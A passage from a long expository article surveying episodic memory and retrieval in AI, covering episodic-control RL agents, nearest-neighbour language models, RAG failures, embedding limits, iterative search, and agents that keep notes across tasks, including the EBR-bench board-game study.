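| 1 | 0.009 | 100 | 0.625 | 10 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 0.019 | 50 | 0.3125 | 4 | 1.25 |
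| 3 | 0.099 | 10 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 7.5, compared with about 4.7 from the plain average used in 2016. If another action had a value of 6, the two methods would lead to different choices.

Pritzel and colleagues tested the agent on 57 Atari games. The table gives median scores on a scale where 0% is conventionally the score from random play and 100% is a human player's score. Prioritised Replay also stores past experiences, but uses them only to train the weights.

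| Frames of play | Neural Episodic Control | Model-Free Episodic Control | Prioritised Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 16.7% | 12.8% | −2.4% |
| 10 million | 54.6% | 45.4% | 22.4% |
| 40 million | 83.3% | 61.9% | 89.0% |

Neural Episodic Control had lost its early lead by 40 million frames, about 185 hours of play. Its mean score, which a few very high results can dominate, was by then lower than that of every rival except the 2016 controller. Part of the early lead came from the way the weight-based agents handled rewards. They treated every reward above 1 as 1 to keep training stable, so they had no reason to prefer a large reward to a small one in *Ms. Pac-Man*. But Neural Episodic Control also learned faster at *Pong* and *Boxing*, where this limit made no difference.

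### What a stored return leaves out

This lookup resembles attention in a transformer, but the stored values differ. Each value in attention is a long list of numbers that can describe the surrounding text, while each value in an episodic controller is a single number, the estimated return from one action.

In the earlier example of the red sphere and the blue pyramid, an episodic controller rewarded only for reaching the pyramid would store high values for the moves that led there. Those values would not help the agent find the sphere and might mislead it. The agent would have to collect new returns or go back over the full episode with the sphere as its goal, as methods that rehearse possible future goals do.

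Learning a task faster is different from succeeding at a task without having trained on it. The two Atari studies tested only faster learning, because the agents were scored on the same games they trained on. The results are good evidence that stored episodes speed up learning, but very little evidence about latent learning.

### Picking up where it left off

Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Been There, Done That*, studied agents that meet many small tasks, some of which come back. Their agent already had a working memory, a list of numbers *c* that changed as it explored a task and reset when the task ended. They added a long-term store, which saved the final state of working memory together with a cue that identified the task. When a similar cue appeared, the agent added the saved state to its current one:

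*c*(new) = *i* ∘ *c*(input) + *f* ∘ *c*(previous) + *r* ∘ *c*(retrieved)

The gates *i*, *f* and *r* are lists of numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much each source contributes, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

In the simplest experiment, the agent had ten pulls on a slot machine with ten arms. One arm paid out 90% of the time and the others 10%, so on average, choosing at random would win 1.8 times and always choosing the best arm would win 9 times. A barcode identified the machine. The researchers regularly reshuffled which barcode went with which high-paying arm, so that the agent could not learn the pairings in its weights. The agent with the long-term store did far better than one without it, even when the agent without it could see the barcodes.

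A second version replaced the barcodes with handwritten characters, drawn differently at each appearance. The agent's choices improved each time a character returned. The researchers had frozen its weights, so the memory must have caused the improvement. But performance fell to chance when Ritter and colleagues supplied the retrieved state as an extra input instead of adding it to working memory.

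The third experiment is the most relevant to generalisation. Each machine had two arms, each with its own character, and the arms reappeared in new pairs. A retrieved memory therefore usually included an arm that was no longer there, and it could have the familiar arm on the opposite side. The agent still improved as characters reappeared, so it could use part of an old memory in a new situation. But it had formed all its memories while looking for the arm that gave the most reward, and that was still its goal. The experiment therefore tested more than speed on a fixed task, because the agent had to handle new combinations of familiar parts, but it didn't test whether the agent could use old information for a new purpose.

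### MERLIN and the closed doors

*Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (Wayne, Hung and colleagues, 2018) describes MERLIN, an agent that learns more like Tolman's rats. At every step, one network compresses what the agent sees into a short list of numbers and stores the list in memory. This network learns mainly by predicting what comes next and reconstructing what the agent has just seen, and it also predicts the return. A separate network chooses actions and can read the memory.

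The latent learning task has three phases. MERLIN first collects apples in a T-shaped maze, where each arm contains a different object that earns no points yet. It then collects more apples in a long corridor. Finally, it returns to the maze, where the doors to both arms are now closed and a glass case shows one of the two objects. MERLIN can open only one door. It gets 10 points for the object shown in the case and loses 3 for the other.

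MERLIN learned to choose the right door. At the start of the last phase, it read most strongly from a memory of approaching the same object in the first phase. The comparison agents chose at random, including one that also had an external memory. That agent had to learn from rewards what to store, but its training method could trace a reward back only 20 steps, or 1.3 seconds. The agent saw the object long before that, so the reward for opening a door could not affect what it stored when it saw the object. MERLIN avoided this problem because it stored what it saw whether or not a reward followed. On some other tasks, tracing rewards back ten times as far helped the comparison agent, but it still did worse than MERLIN.

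Wayne and colleagues also varied how strongly MERLIN's stored representations had to predict the return. The representations became insensitive to rewards when this requirement was too weak, and lost other details of what the agent had seen when it was too strong. An agent that may need those details later has a reason to store them even if they don't help it predict its present rewards.

However, MERLIN had practised the final choice during training, which repeated all three phases many times with new objects and rewarded the correct door each time. The agent could therefore learn that objects in the first phase would matter later. Tolman's rats had no such practice. MERLIN's memory also started each episode empty, so the experiment tested whether the agent could retain a detail for use later in the same episode. Unlike the latent goals in the simulated mazes of Lampinen and colleagues,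 it did not test whether an episode from training could serve a goal that the agent had never pursued in that place.

### Learning how to use an old episode

Episodic controllers use a fixed rule to turn memories into an estimate, but later researchers trained the network to decide how to use its memories. *Retrieval Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Friesen and colleagues, 2022) gives each moment in a stored episode two summaries, one of what happened before it and one of what happened after. The agent searches the first kind for a situation like its own and reads the second to find out what followed. An added penalty discourages the agent from taking in more retrieved information than it needs.

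Goyal and colleagues' agent learned faster and scored higher on Atari games when it retrieved from its own past play. Retrieval also helped in three simulated multi-task environments, where the agent learned from recorded data. In these environments, it retrieved episodes from other agents and, in some experiments, from other tasks. These results show that experience with one task can help an agent learn another, although the agent still trained on the task it was learning.

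Humphreys, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Large-Scale Retrieval for Reinforcement Learning*, used a much larger store of about 50 million positions from expert games of Go on a small 9 × 9 board. For each position, their agent retrieved similar ones along with the moves that followed, the final board and the result. The researchers gave this information to the network as extra input rather than averaging past results, which would often mislead because a difference of one stone can change who wins. During training, they prevented positions from retrieving their own game and sometimes substituted irrelevant neighbours so that the network would not rely on everything it received.

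The agent with retrieval made better predictions and played better than an agent that only trained on the games. When the researchers added games against its test opponent to the store, the agent also improved without further training. New information can therefore help an agent immediately, without changing its weights. The experiments tested the agent on new positions in Go, but not on a new task.

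| Study | What the memory held | What was new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Blundell and colleagues | Highest return from each action | Similar states in the same game |
| Pritzel and colleagues | Estimated return from each action | Similar states in the same game |
| Ritter and colleagues | Results of earlier exploration | New pairings of familiar arms |
| Wayne and colleagues | Compressed observations from the current episode | Objects and their positions |
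| Goyal and colleagues | Episodes, some from other agents and tasks | Source of the experience |
| Humphreys and colleagues | Positions, later moves and results | Positions and opponent's games |

### Episodic control since 2025

Language models have given episodic control a new way to recognise similar situations. *Memory-Driven Self-Improvement for Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the 2016 rule of storing the highest return, but compares states and actions through a language model's representation of their descriptions. *Agentic Episodic Control* (2025) stores only the best action so far for each state, and finds that one neighbour is often enough. In *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which does not use a language model, teams of agents still generally replace a stored return only with a higher one,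 and each memory also links to the state that came next.

Other designs leave the language model's weights unchanged and improve only its memory. In *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model reviews each finished episode and estimates how much every action contributed to the result. The agent stores the resulting returns and uses them to judge later actions. *MemRL* (2026) stores each original experience with the request that prompted it and a score for its usefulness. It first finds experiences with similar requests, then uses their scores to choose among them. In *MemQ* (2026), a new memory starts with the average score of the memories the agent retrieved while making it.

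These last two designs keep the original experience, so they are better suited to latent learning than a table of returns. However, the scores could still stop the agent from retrieving a useful episode. An episode that contributed nothing to past tasks will have a low score, even if it contains a detail that a new task requires. A fair test would give the agent such a task and check whether it retrieves the episode.

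### Language models that explore without rewards

*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* is based on the rat experiments but uses no separate memory. Ordinarily, a language model writes several answers to a problem, and the training algorithm makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. In the first, unrewarded stage, the algorithm gives every answer the same positive weight, whether it is right or wrong, while a penalty keeps the model from changing too much. In the next stage, the model starts receiving rewards for correct answers.

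These are average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for four of the six models:

| Model | Before training | After unrewarded stage | Rewards throughout | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.8% | 25.8% | 39.1% | 39.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4% | 22.3% | 40.6% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.5% | 30.9% | 32.4% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.0% | 52.0% | 54.8% | 55.6% |

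The Llama models' scores rose a lot in the unrewarded stage, but this may not reflect better mathematics. Before training, the 8-billion-weight Llama model scored 23.0% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, while the 3-billion-weight model scored 45.6%. The larger model probably lost marks for something other than its arithmetic, such as how it presented its answers. The unrewarded stage could have fixed that by making the model's usual answers more likely.

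Starting training without rewards added between 0.4 and 3.1 points to the final average. The smallest Qwen model gained the most, but 2.5 of its 3.1 points came from three more correct answers on one short competition exam and two more on another. The reported scores also come from each model's best point in training, and the two-stage models may have trained for longer in total. The evidence for a lasting benefit is therefore weak.

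Results on interface tasks, such as choosing what to tap on a phone screen, were mixed. On a benchmark of multi-step Android tasks, the smaller Qwen model chose the right step 38.6% of the time before training, 49.1% after the unrewarded stage and 50.6% after both stages. The larger model fell from 56.9% before training to 51.0% after both stages, about the same as when it was trained with rewards throughout.

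The paper also gives a proof that the unrewarded stage can't make a model worse on average. But the proof assumes that wherever the model's current answers differ from the reference model's, the difference favours better answers, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

All these results concern general skill at solving problems, whereas latent learning, as Lampinen and colleagues use the term, means using a particular fact in a new task. Researchers could test for latent learning by mentioning an invented baker in the mathematics problems, naming the town where the baker lives even though no answer depends on it, and later asking which baker lives in that town.

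## Language models with working retrieval

In Lampinen and colleagues' main experiments, the network always received a relevant document. A language model in ordinary use has to find one, often in a very large store. Retrieval-augmented generation, the usual method, puts the text it finds into the model's input. A nearest-neighbour language model instead uses stored text to adjust the probability of the next token.

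### From stored text to an answer

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, starts by cutting documents into short passages. A neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, which the system stores in an index. When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector too. The system picks the passages whose vectors score highest against the question's vector and copies their text into the model's input. The model then answers by in-context learning. Developers can add documents without further training.

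The nearest-neighbour language model, which Khandelwal and colleagues introduced in 2020, stores much smaller items. A trained model reads through a collection of text, and at every token the system saves a pair. The key is the model's internal vector for the words so far, and the value is the token that came next. To predict a new token, the system finds the *k* stored keys closest to the current vector and lets each vote for its value. The share of the vote for a token *y* is

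*p*_kNN(*y*) ∝ Σ exp(−*d*ᵢ / *τ*), summed over the neighbours whose value is *y*

where *d*ᵢ is the distance to neighbour *i*, and *τ* controls how much more the close neighbours count. The system then mixes this share with the model's own probability:

*p* = *λ* · *p*_kNN + (1 − *λ*) · *p*_LM

Suppose that the model gives the right token a probability of only 0.02, but six of ten equally close neighbours have it as their value, so that *p*_kNN is 0.6. With *λ* = 0.25, a common setting, the result is

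0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.165

If none of the neighbours has the right token, that token's probability falls from 0.02 to 0.015, which raises the loss by ln(0.02 / 0.015) ≈ 0.29. No miss can raise it by more than that. A hit that lifts the probability from 0.02 to 0.165 lowers the loss by ln(0.165 / 0.02) ≈ 2.1, enough to offset seven misses. Retrieval can therefore lower the average loss even if it makes most individual predictions slightly worse.

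This design is unlikely to fix the reversal curse. From "Plato taught Aristotle", the system stores "Aristotle" under a key for "Plato taught". It also stores "Plato", but under a key computed from the text before the sentence, when the model had not yet read "Aristotle". There is therefore no particular reason to expect a question about Aristotle's teacher to match that key. RAG would retrieve the whole sentence, which the model can read in either direction.

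### Rare words in ordinary grammar

Complementary learning systems theory suggests that stored episodes should help most where slow learning has had little practice. Liu and Kim (2026) tested this idea on grammar in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*. "The ferrets are asleep" is correct and "The ferrets is asleep" is not, however rarely someone has seen the word "ferret". People seem to judge such contrasts fairly well even when the words are rare, but language models make many more mistakes.

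Liu and Kim tested models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The pairs covered subject-verb agreement, questions with words such as "who" and "what", and relative clauses, as in "The dogs that chased the cat are tired". The researchers sorted the pairs by the average frequency of their content words in each model's training data.

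The experiments used two models, each tested with and without a nearest-neighbour store. One was a small GPT-2 network with 124 million weights. It was trained on 50 million words, roughly the amount a young child hears, taken from speech to children, conversation, children's stories and subtitles. The other was GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on web text.

| Construction | Content words | Child-scale model, without → with store | GPT-2 XL, without → with store |
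|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | Common | 91% → 90% | 96% → 95% |
| Subject–verb agreement | Rare | 60% → 76% | 71% → 83% |
| Questions | Common | 92% → 88% | 93% → 93% |
| Questions | Rare | 61% → 70% | 69% → 74% |
| Relative clauses | Common | 88% → 89% | 89% → 95% |
| Relative clauses | Rare | 48% → 65% | 41% → 70% |

In the child-scale model, the store raised accuracy on rare words by an average of 14 points (95% confidence interval 11.5 to 16.6). Accuracy on common words fell by 1.3 points, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. GPT-2 XL gained 15.3 points on rare words and 1.7 on common ones. The gain on common words came entirely from relative clauses. The gap between rare and common words narrowed in all six comparisons, but some of it remained in each.

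Part of this pattern could be a ceiling effect, because a model that already scores 92% has little room to improve. Liu and Kim also ran a regression on the odds of a correct answer, which reduces this problem, and still found a significantly larger benefit for rare words. On the regression's scale, the gap between rare and common words shrank by about a third, from 1.52 to 1.00. The gains may also be slightly overstated, because the researchers reported results from settings that had generally worked well on rare words. Those settings used 16 neighbours, and using one or 1,024 gave worse results on rare words in every case.

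The neighbours that helped most were sentences with the same structure. When Liu and Kim replaced the keys with vectors that mainly represented word meanings, the store usually either didn't help or did harm. They also separated retrieved sentences by whether they contained the construction under test. For rare words, randomly chosen sentences with the construction did at least as well as the most similar sentences without it. For a test sentence about ferrets, a stored sentence about pianos with the same kind of relative clause may be more useful than another sentence about ferrets.

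In the child-scale model, only 15% of the neighbours retrieved for rare-word relative clauses contained a relative clause, compared with 70% in GPT-2 XL. This may be one reason the larger model gained more on that construction.

These results support the part of the theory about rare experience. They provide less evidence about latent learning, because choosing the more probable sentence is close to what the models were trained to do. The memory also had to help with familiar grammar around unfamiliar words, which is easier than using an old fact for a new purpose.

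### Rare words as the answer

In *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) seemingly reached the opposite conclusion. Many researchers had expected a nearest-neighbour store to help with rare tokens, since a single stored example might be enough. Nishida and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL a store of about 117 million tokens from Wikipedia, which the model had not been trained on, and rearranged the data so that many tokens in the test text were rare in the store.

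The store improved prediction overall. Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token, fell from 17.3 to 15.7 (lower is better). But the gain came from common tokens. For tokens that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the store, the neighbours gave the right answer a lower average probability than the model did alone. The averages for three tokens show the pattern, with the mixture calculated at *λ* = 0.25:

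| Right token | Times in store | Model alone | Neighbours alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 6 | 0.320 | 0.029 | 0.247 |
| intoxicated | 5 | 0.518 | 0.137 | 0.423 |
| song | 67,141 | 0.421 | 0.525 | 0.447 |

The main problem was finding the right entry. When the right token occurred fewer than ten times in the store, most searches did not return it among their 1,024 neighbours. The keys for a rare token were scattered, and the nearest key usually belonged to a different token. Compressing the keys also distorted those of rare tokens more than those of common ones.

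Nishida and colleagues compared average probabilities, which could hide some benefit. A hit can reduce the loss by much more than a miss increases it, so a store that occasionally finds a rare token might lower that token's average loss even while lowering its average probability. The low hit rates are still strong evidence that an exact record of a rare event is of little use if the search can't find it.

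### Good recall, poor reasoning

In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) added nearest-neighbour stores to three open models, now several generations old, with 7 to 8 billion weights. One store held 610 million tokens, mostly from news and Wikipedia, and the other held 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. Each store helped the models predict text similar to its contents, and both often helped with simple classification, such as judging whether a review is positive.

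Some of those gains had little to do with relevant memories. The textbook store raised Llama 2's accuracy on film reviews from 79.7% to 82.6%. In one case that Geng and colleagues examined, the retrieved passages were unrelated to the review but happened to contain positive words.

On tasks that require reasoning, the stores usually lowered accuracy, though often by less than a percentage point. In one of the larger drops, Llama 2's accuracy on school-level mathematics problems fell from 14.8% to 12.1% with the general store. One question asked for an actor who starred in *Stargate SG-1* and also guest-starred in a particular episode of *Twin Peaks*. Without a store, the model correctly answered Don S. Davis. With one, the retrieved neighbours came only from passages about *Stargate*, and they changed the answer to another member of its cast.

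Geng and colleagues tested how much of this was a search problem by building stores that included the test questions and their answers, so that the right answer was always among the neighbours. Llama 3's accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different Wikipedia pages, rose from 25.1% to 49.9%, so better retrieval would help a great deal. But about half the answers were still wrong, because the other neighbours and the model's own prediction could outweigh the right token.

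### How the three results fit together

Liu and Kim counted a sentence as rare if its content words were rare, while Nishida and colleagues looked at rare tokens that the model had to predict. In "The ferrets that saw the dog are asleep", the grammar depends on "are", one of the most common words in English. A store contains many examples of "are" after a plural subject, so the search can succeed even if "ferrets" is rare.

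The two studies also score the model differently. Nishida and colleagues measure how well it predicts words, while Liu and Kim test whether it favours the grammatical sentence in a pair. Suppose the model has to choose between two rare words, and neither appears among the neighbours. Retrieval cuts both probabilities by a quarter, which worsens the prediction score but doesn't change which sentence the model favours. To help in Liu and Kim's test, the store only has to favour the grammatical sentence, even if that sentence remains improbable.

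Geng and colleagues tested tasks that require combining passages, such as finding the overlap between two cast lists. A vote over next tokens cannot do this by itself, because each neighbour contributes only a word that once followed a similar passage. The vote works when the answer continues a familiar pattern, as in grammar. When the answer depends on several passages, the model has to combine them itself, while the neighbours make words that fit only part of the question more likely.

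### Supplying an answer and enabling an inference

A higher score with retrieval can mean that the retrieved text stated the answer, or that the model inferred the answer from it. Success is evidence for the theory of latent learning only in the second case. Reversing a retrieved sentence takes a small inference, and a syllogism takes a larger one, since neither premise states the conclusion.

The improved HotpotQA score in the experiment by Geng and colleagues belongs to the first kind, since the store contained the answers to the test questions. Most everyday uses of RAG probably do too. When a company connects a chatbot to its own documents, it mainly wants the chatbot to state facts the model was never trained on. That is useful, but it has little to do with recovering information the model stored and can't access.

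Researchers could separate the difficulty of search and reading from the difficulty of inference by storing each fact in different forms. Accuracy when the answer is stored in the right form measures search and reading, and any drop when only the original experience is stored measures how much harder the inference is. As with WikiProfile, the comparison should include only facts that the model has already stored.

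### Queries that do not resemble the memory

An inference often needs a memory that looks nothing like the question. *BRIGHT*, a benchmark for this kind of search, includes a programmer's complaint about missing debug messages. According to *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026), the useful document is a configuration file that sets the level of detail in the program's log to "info". The file doesn't mention the problem, so finding it requires guessing the cause. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes another part of the benchmark, where the task is to find solved problems that use the same theorem as a new problem. Two such problems can be about entirely different things.

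In the five tasks of *OBLIQ-Bench* (2026), a reasoning model can confirm that a document is relevant by reading it, but current search systems have trouble finding the document. One task is to find tweets that imply a particular stance without stating it. A model could in principle read every document, but this would take far too much compute for a large document store.

*OBLIQ-IR* (2026) trains a search system for four of these tasks. A language model first describes a hidden property of a document, then writes queries that other documents with the same property would satisfy, without reusing the original document's wording. This gives the encoder practice with indirect queries. But developers must decide in advance which kinds of hidden property will matter, and part of the appeal of an episodic memory was avoiding that decision.

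Recall can also get worse as similar memories accumulate in the store. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) measured how recall declines in a memory that searches by vector similarity. When memories faded with time but had no competitors, recall declined much more slowly than it does in people, with a forgetting-curve exponent about 50 times smaller. Adding similar memories made the decline steeper and more like the human one. A system can therefore lose track of an episode even if it never deletes anything.

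### How much a single vector can represent

There is also a mathematical limit on searching with one vector per document. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, considered a store of *n* documents from which a user might want any set of *k*. Suppose all vectors have length 1, and every wanted document must outscore every unwanted one by at least 2*γ*. Each possible set then needs its own query vector, and the required margin keeps these vectors a certain distance apart. Only so many fit into a space with *d* dimensions, so

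*d* ≥ ln *C*(*n*, *k*) / ln(1 + 1/*γ*)

where *C*(*n*, *k*) is the number of possible sets. With a million documents and *γ* = 0.1, being able to return every possible pair takes at least 12 dimensions. Returning every possible set of 100 takes at least 425, and every set of 1,000 takes 3,296. Most systems for searching the web use fewer than 1,000.

The limit is therefore serious for a search that must return arbitrary large collections, but much less so for an episodic memory that needs one or two old experiences at a time. However, the formula gives only the minimum number of dimensions. In an idealised test, Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit the answers, without encoding any text. They needed more than 18 dimensions for all pairs of 100 documents, although the formula requires only 4.

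They then built LIMIT, a very simple test with 50,000 short documents about what invented people like. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a certain thing, and exactly two documents are relevant. The best single-vector systems had trouble getting even 20% of the relevant documents into their top 100, while an old keyword-matching method was nearly perfect. But in a small version with 46 documents, replacing the items with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", cut the keyword method's score by 89%, to below that of most of the neural systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro read all 46 documents at once, with the original wording, and answered all 1,000 queries correctly.

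A shortage of dimensions can't explain all these failures. The directly fitted vectors with 12 dimensions solved the small version of LIMIT, while real systems with hundreds or thousands of dimensions failed it. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) also points out that the theory doesn't imply that LIMIT itself needs a large dimension.

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) offer a better explanation in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*. They kept the document vectors fixed and calculated, for each query, a vector that would retrieve as many of the right documents as possible. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the right documents. This shows that the index allowed good retrieval, but it doesn't prove that an encoder could work out such vectors from the wording of a query, because the researchers used the right answers to calculate them.

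The researchers then trained encoders on some of the queries and tested them on others. On BRIGHT, the larger encoder found 98.2% of the relevant documents for its training queries but only 24.5% for new queries. On LIMIT, it found all the relevant documents for its training queries but 6.8% for new ones, although its training had included every relevant document.

An external memory therefore moves part of the generalisation problem into the search. The encoder is a network trained by gradient descent, and it can learn to answer familiar queries without learning what makes a document relevant to a new one. The encoder's design also matters. A system that keeps a separate vector for each token, and compares the query's tokens with the document's, found 99.8% of the relevant documents for new queries on LIMIT. Comparing tokens helps when the query and document share words or close synonyms,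 but it may not help with the programmer's missing messages.

Wikum and colleagues also proved that learning a good encoder can be extremely hard even when one exists. In their artificial task, a small network could retrieve every document perfectly, but any learner that sees only averages over the training data would need exponentially many averages to do noticeably better than chance. Changing one word of a query in this task can completely change which documents are right. Real queries are usually less sensitive to small changes, so the proof doesn't show that this difficulty explains the results on BRIGHT.

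### Searching in steps

A language model can make up for a weak search by using what it finds to write the next query, as in the earlier example of the drug and the embryo.

Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, tested this approach on 1,186 chemistry questions that require one to four linked facts. They used 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered from its weights alone, then with every necessary passage in its input, and then by searching for passages itself. When searching, it could run up to five searches, each returning ten passages, and it wrote a partial answer before writing the next query.

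For three of the models, the researchers added another condition, in which the model had all the necessary passages and also received an instruction to reason step by step:

| Model | Weights alone | All evidence at once | All evidence, with reasoning | Search in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.3% | 56.3% | 78.1% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | 37.5% | 68.1% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
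| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 39.8% | 73.3% | 83.2% | 86.1% |
| Average of all 11 models | 37.2% | 69.1% | Not tested | 80.9% |

Surprisingly, GPT-4o did better when it searched in steps than when it received exactly the right passages. A lack of written reasoning accounts for about four fifths of the difference. When GPT-4o had all the evidence, it usually answered in about ten tokens, which is too few to work through the steps. When it could reason before answering from the same evidence, searching in steps kept an advantage of only 3 to 4 points.

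Astaraki and colleagues attribute the rest to matching each search to the current state of the reasoning. Output length alone doesn't explain it, because the standard version of Claude wrote less when searching than when reasoning over the full evidence. However, the searches covered the whole collection, which may have included passages that stated a fact more clearly than the chosen ones. The experiment therefore supports reasoning over evidence more strongly than searching in steps itself. In practice, models aren't given the ideal passages, and several searches may be the only way to find them.

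The searches also went wrong in ways that a perfect memory would avoid. On questions that the models couldn't answer from their weights, average accuracy was 77.9% when the searches found something about every necessary step and 49.2% when they missed at least one. In some runs, the model kept searching for a wrong chemical that was similar to the right one. Accuracy was 30.9% in those runs and 84.8% in the others. Those runs may also have involved harder questions, so the wrong chemical may not explain the whole difference.

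In 87.3% of the wrong answers, the retrieved text contained the correct entity or claim, but the model chose another, gave a vague answer or mixed several together. Geng and colleagues saw a similar result when they guaranteed that the right neighbour was retrieved. Some of the wrong answers counted here are weaker evidence that the model failed to use what it found, because five searches can return 50 passages, and the right name may occur among them without any indication that it answers the question.

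### Known answers lost to retrieved text

Retrieval can also make a model fail on a question it would have got right. Astaraki and colleagues call this parametric memory suppression and measure it as

answers correct from the weights but wrong with retrieval / all answers correct from the weights

The average rate was 6.7%, ranging from 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1% for Mistral Large, an older model. For Mistral Large, this was about 54 of the 383 questions it could answer unaided. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses that the model wouldn't have repeated in any case, so the rate probably overstates the harm a little.

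Retrieval can make a nearest-neighbour model's answer worse. When Geng and colleagues asked for the largest supermarket chain in the United Kingdom, the language model alone correctly answered Tesco. One of the closest stored passages called Asda a "supermarket giant", and the combined system answered Asda. The passage was on the right subject and wasn't false, but it didn't answer the question.

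In a RAG system, the model processes the passage and could detect this. Astaraki and colleagues suggest that some models don't because training led them to favour text in the input over information in their weights, or because an irrelevant passage early in a chain of searches misdirects the later ones. They did not test these explanations separately. Training a model to rely less on retrieved text might reduce suppression, but the model could then also fail to use a memory that corrects a mistake in its weights.

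## AI agents that keep records of past tasks

People wrote most of the documents that retrieval systems search, but an agent can also build a store of records from its own work. A language-model agent carries out a task by calling tools, such as a web browser or a file editor, and reading the results. By default, its input for the next task includes none of this history, so developers add software that saves information from each task and retrieves it later.

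### What agents save

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, reviewed 435 works on agents whose stored information outlasts a single task. They distinguish the raw record of events from the facts, preferences and skills that agents derive from it. Most current designs use one or more of these forms:

| Form | What the store holds | What survives of the original episode |
|---|---|---|
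| Log | Every observation, action and result, in order | All the text |
| Summary | A shorter account, often rewritten after each task | Whatever seemed important |
| Extracted facts | Separate statements, such as a customer's address | Only those facts, and new values may overwrite old ones |
| Lessons and skills | Rules or procedures drawn from past attempts | Usually very little |
| Searchable notes | Descriptions with tags and links | Depends on whether the note includes the original text |

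A digest can leave out a detail that matters only later, like the red sphere in the earlier maze example. Suppose an agent is speeding up a slow website and sees a warning that the backup disk is nearly full. The lesson "compress images before uploading them" omits the warning, but an agent that later has to find out why the backups stopped can still find it in the log.

Many systems keep what they learned from a task but not a record of the task itself. Reflexion turns failed attempts into written lessons, and Voyager saves successful procedures as reusable skills. Even a log can lack part of what makes a memory episodic, since agents typically log the text of an event without its source or time, as Ding and colleagues observe.

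Details can also fade gradually. *Use and Disuse* (2026) follows two memories that an agent repeatedly rewrites in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The agent kept its knowledge of how to use a desk lamp, which later tasks supported. Its record of a chore with a remote control at first included where the remote had ended up, then shrank to an entry in a list of completed tasks, and then lost its details. This is only one example, but it looks a lot like episodic memory turning into semantic memory.

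Rewriting can also introduce errors. *BioMem* (2026) examined A-MEM, a system of linked notes, on six biomedical tasks. Another language model judged that up to 44% of the notes in one task contained something the original record did not support. The figure stayed below 2% in two other tasks.

### Practice at a board game

If stored experience is useful, an agent should get better at a task by repeating it. The research organisation Epoch AI tests this with EBR-bench, in which agents repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a card game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. The part used in the test has 21 objectives and takes a person 2–4 hours to play through once. The agents get the rulebook and can write notes for later playthroughs.

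In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs. All three stayed far below the 20 objectives an experienced player had reached. They were especially bad at managing fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck runs out. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 fatigue per round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. The agents also tried few of the possible decks, even though only the last fifth of their playthroughs counted towards the score.

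Poor notes were only part of the problem. When Epoch AI gave the models a strategy guide by an experienced player, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. But a later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, so the first result may understate how well the models could use good advice.

Epoch AI has since changed how it measures learning. The current method, described in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, compares each model with itself:

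learning score = best of two playthroughs after practice − best of two playthroughs without practice

Both terms use the better of two games, so luck should inflate them about equally. In July, the scores were zero or negative, but the title of the July report is now out of date. By October, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other frontier models completed two to three more.

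An outside audit pointed out that the agents could learn only through their notes and the summaries that replaced older text when the context window filled up. It found contradictions and irrelevant anecdotes in the notes. Epoch AI declined to make the agents reorganise their notes, because it considers good note-keeping part of the ability being tested. More capable models have since written better notes, but they may also explore more or play better from the same notes, and the learning score doesn't separate these causes. EBR-bench has no version in which agents can search complete records of earlier games, so it can't show whether such records would work better than notes.

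The best results came partly from exploiting a single card that let players avoid much of the game's difficulty. GPT-6 Astra's scores jumped when it used this card, as the best human player had done. Epoch AI then banned the card. An agent can store a trick like this in one line of notes, so it doesn't need a record of the game in which it found the trick.

### The missing condition

A poor score on a memory test does not show which part of the memory system failed. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides the system's work into summarising, storing and retrieving, and uses questions designed to expose failures in each. In one test, a system read that a character called Thorne starts work on a small clockwork automaton only if his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. A model with access to the system's memories then had to say whether Thorne would start one on a day when his motivation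 was about 5.

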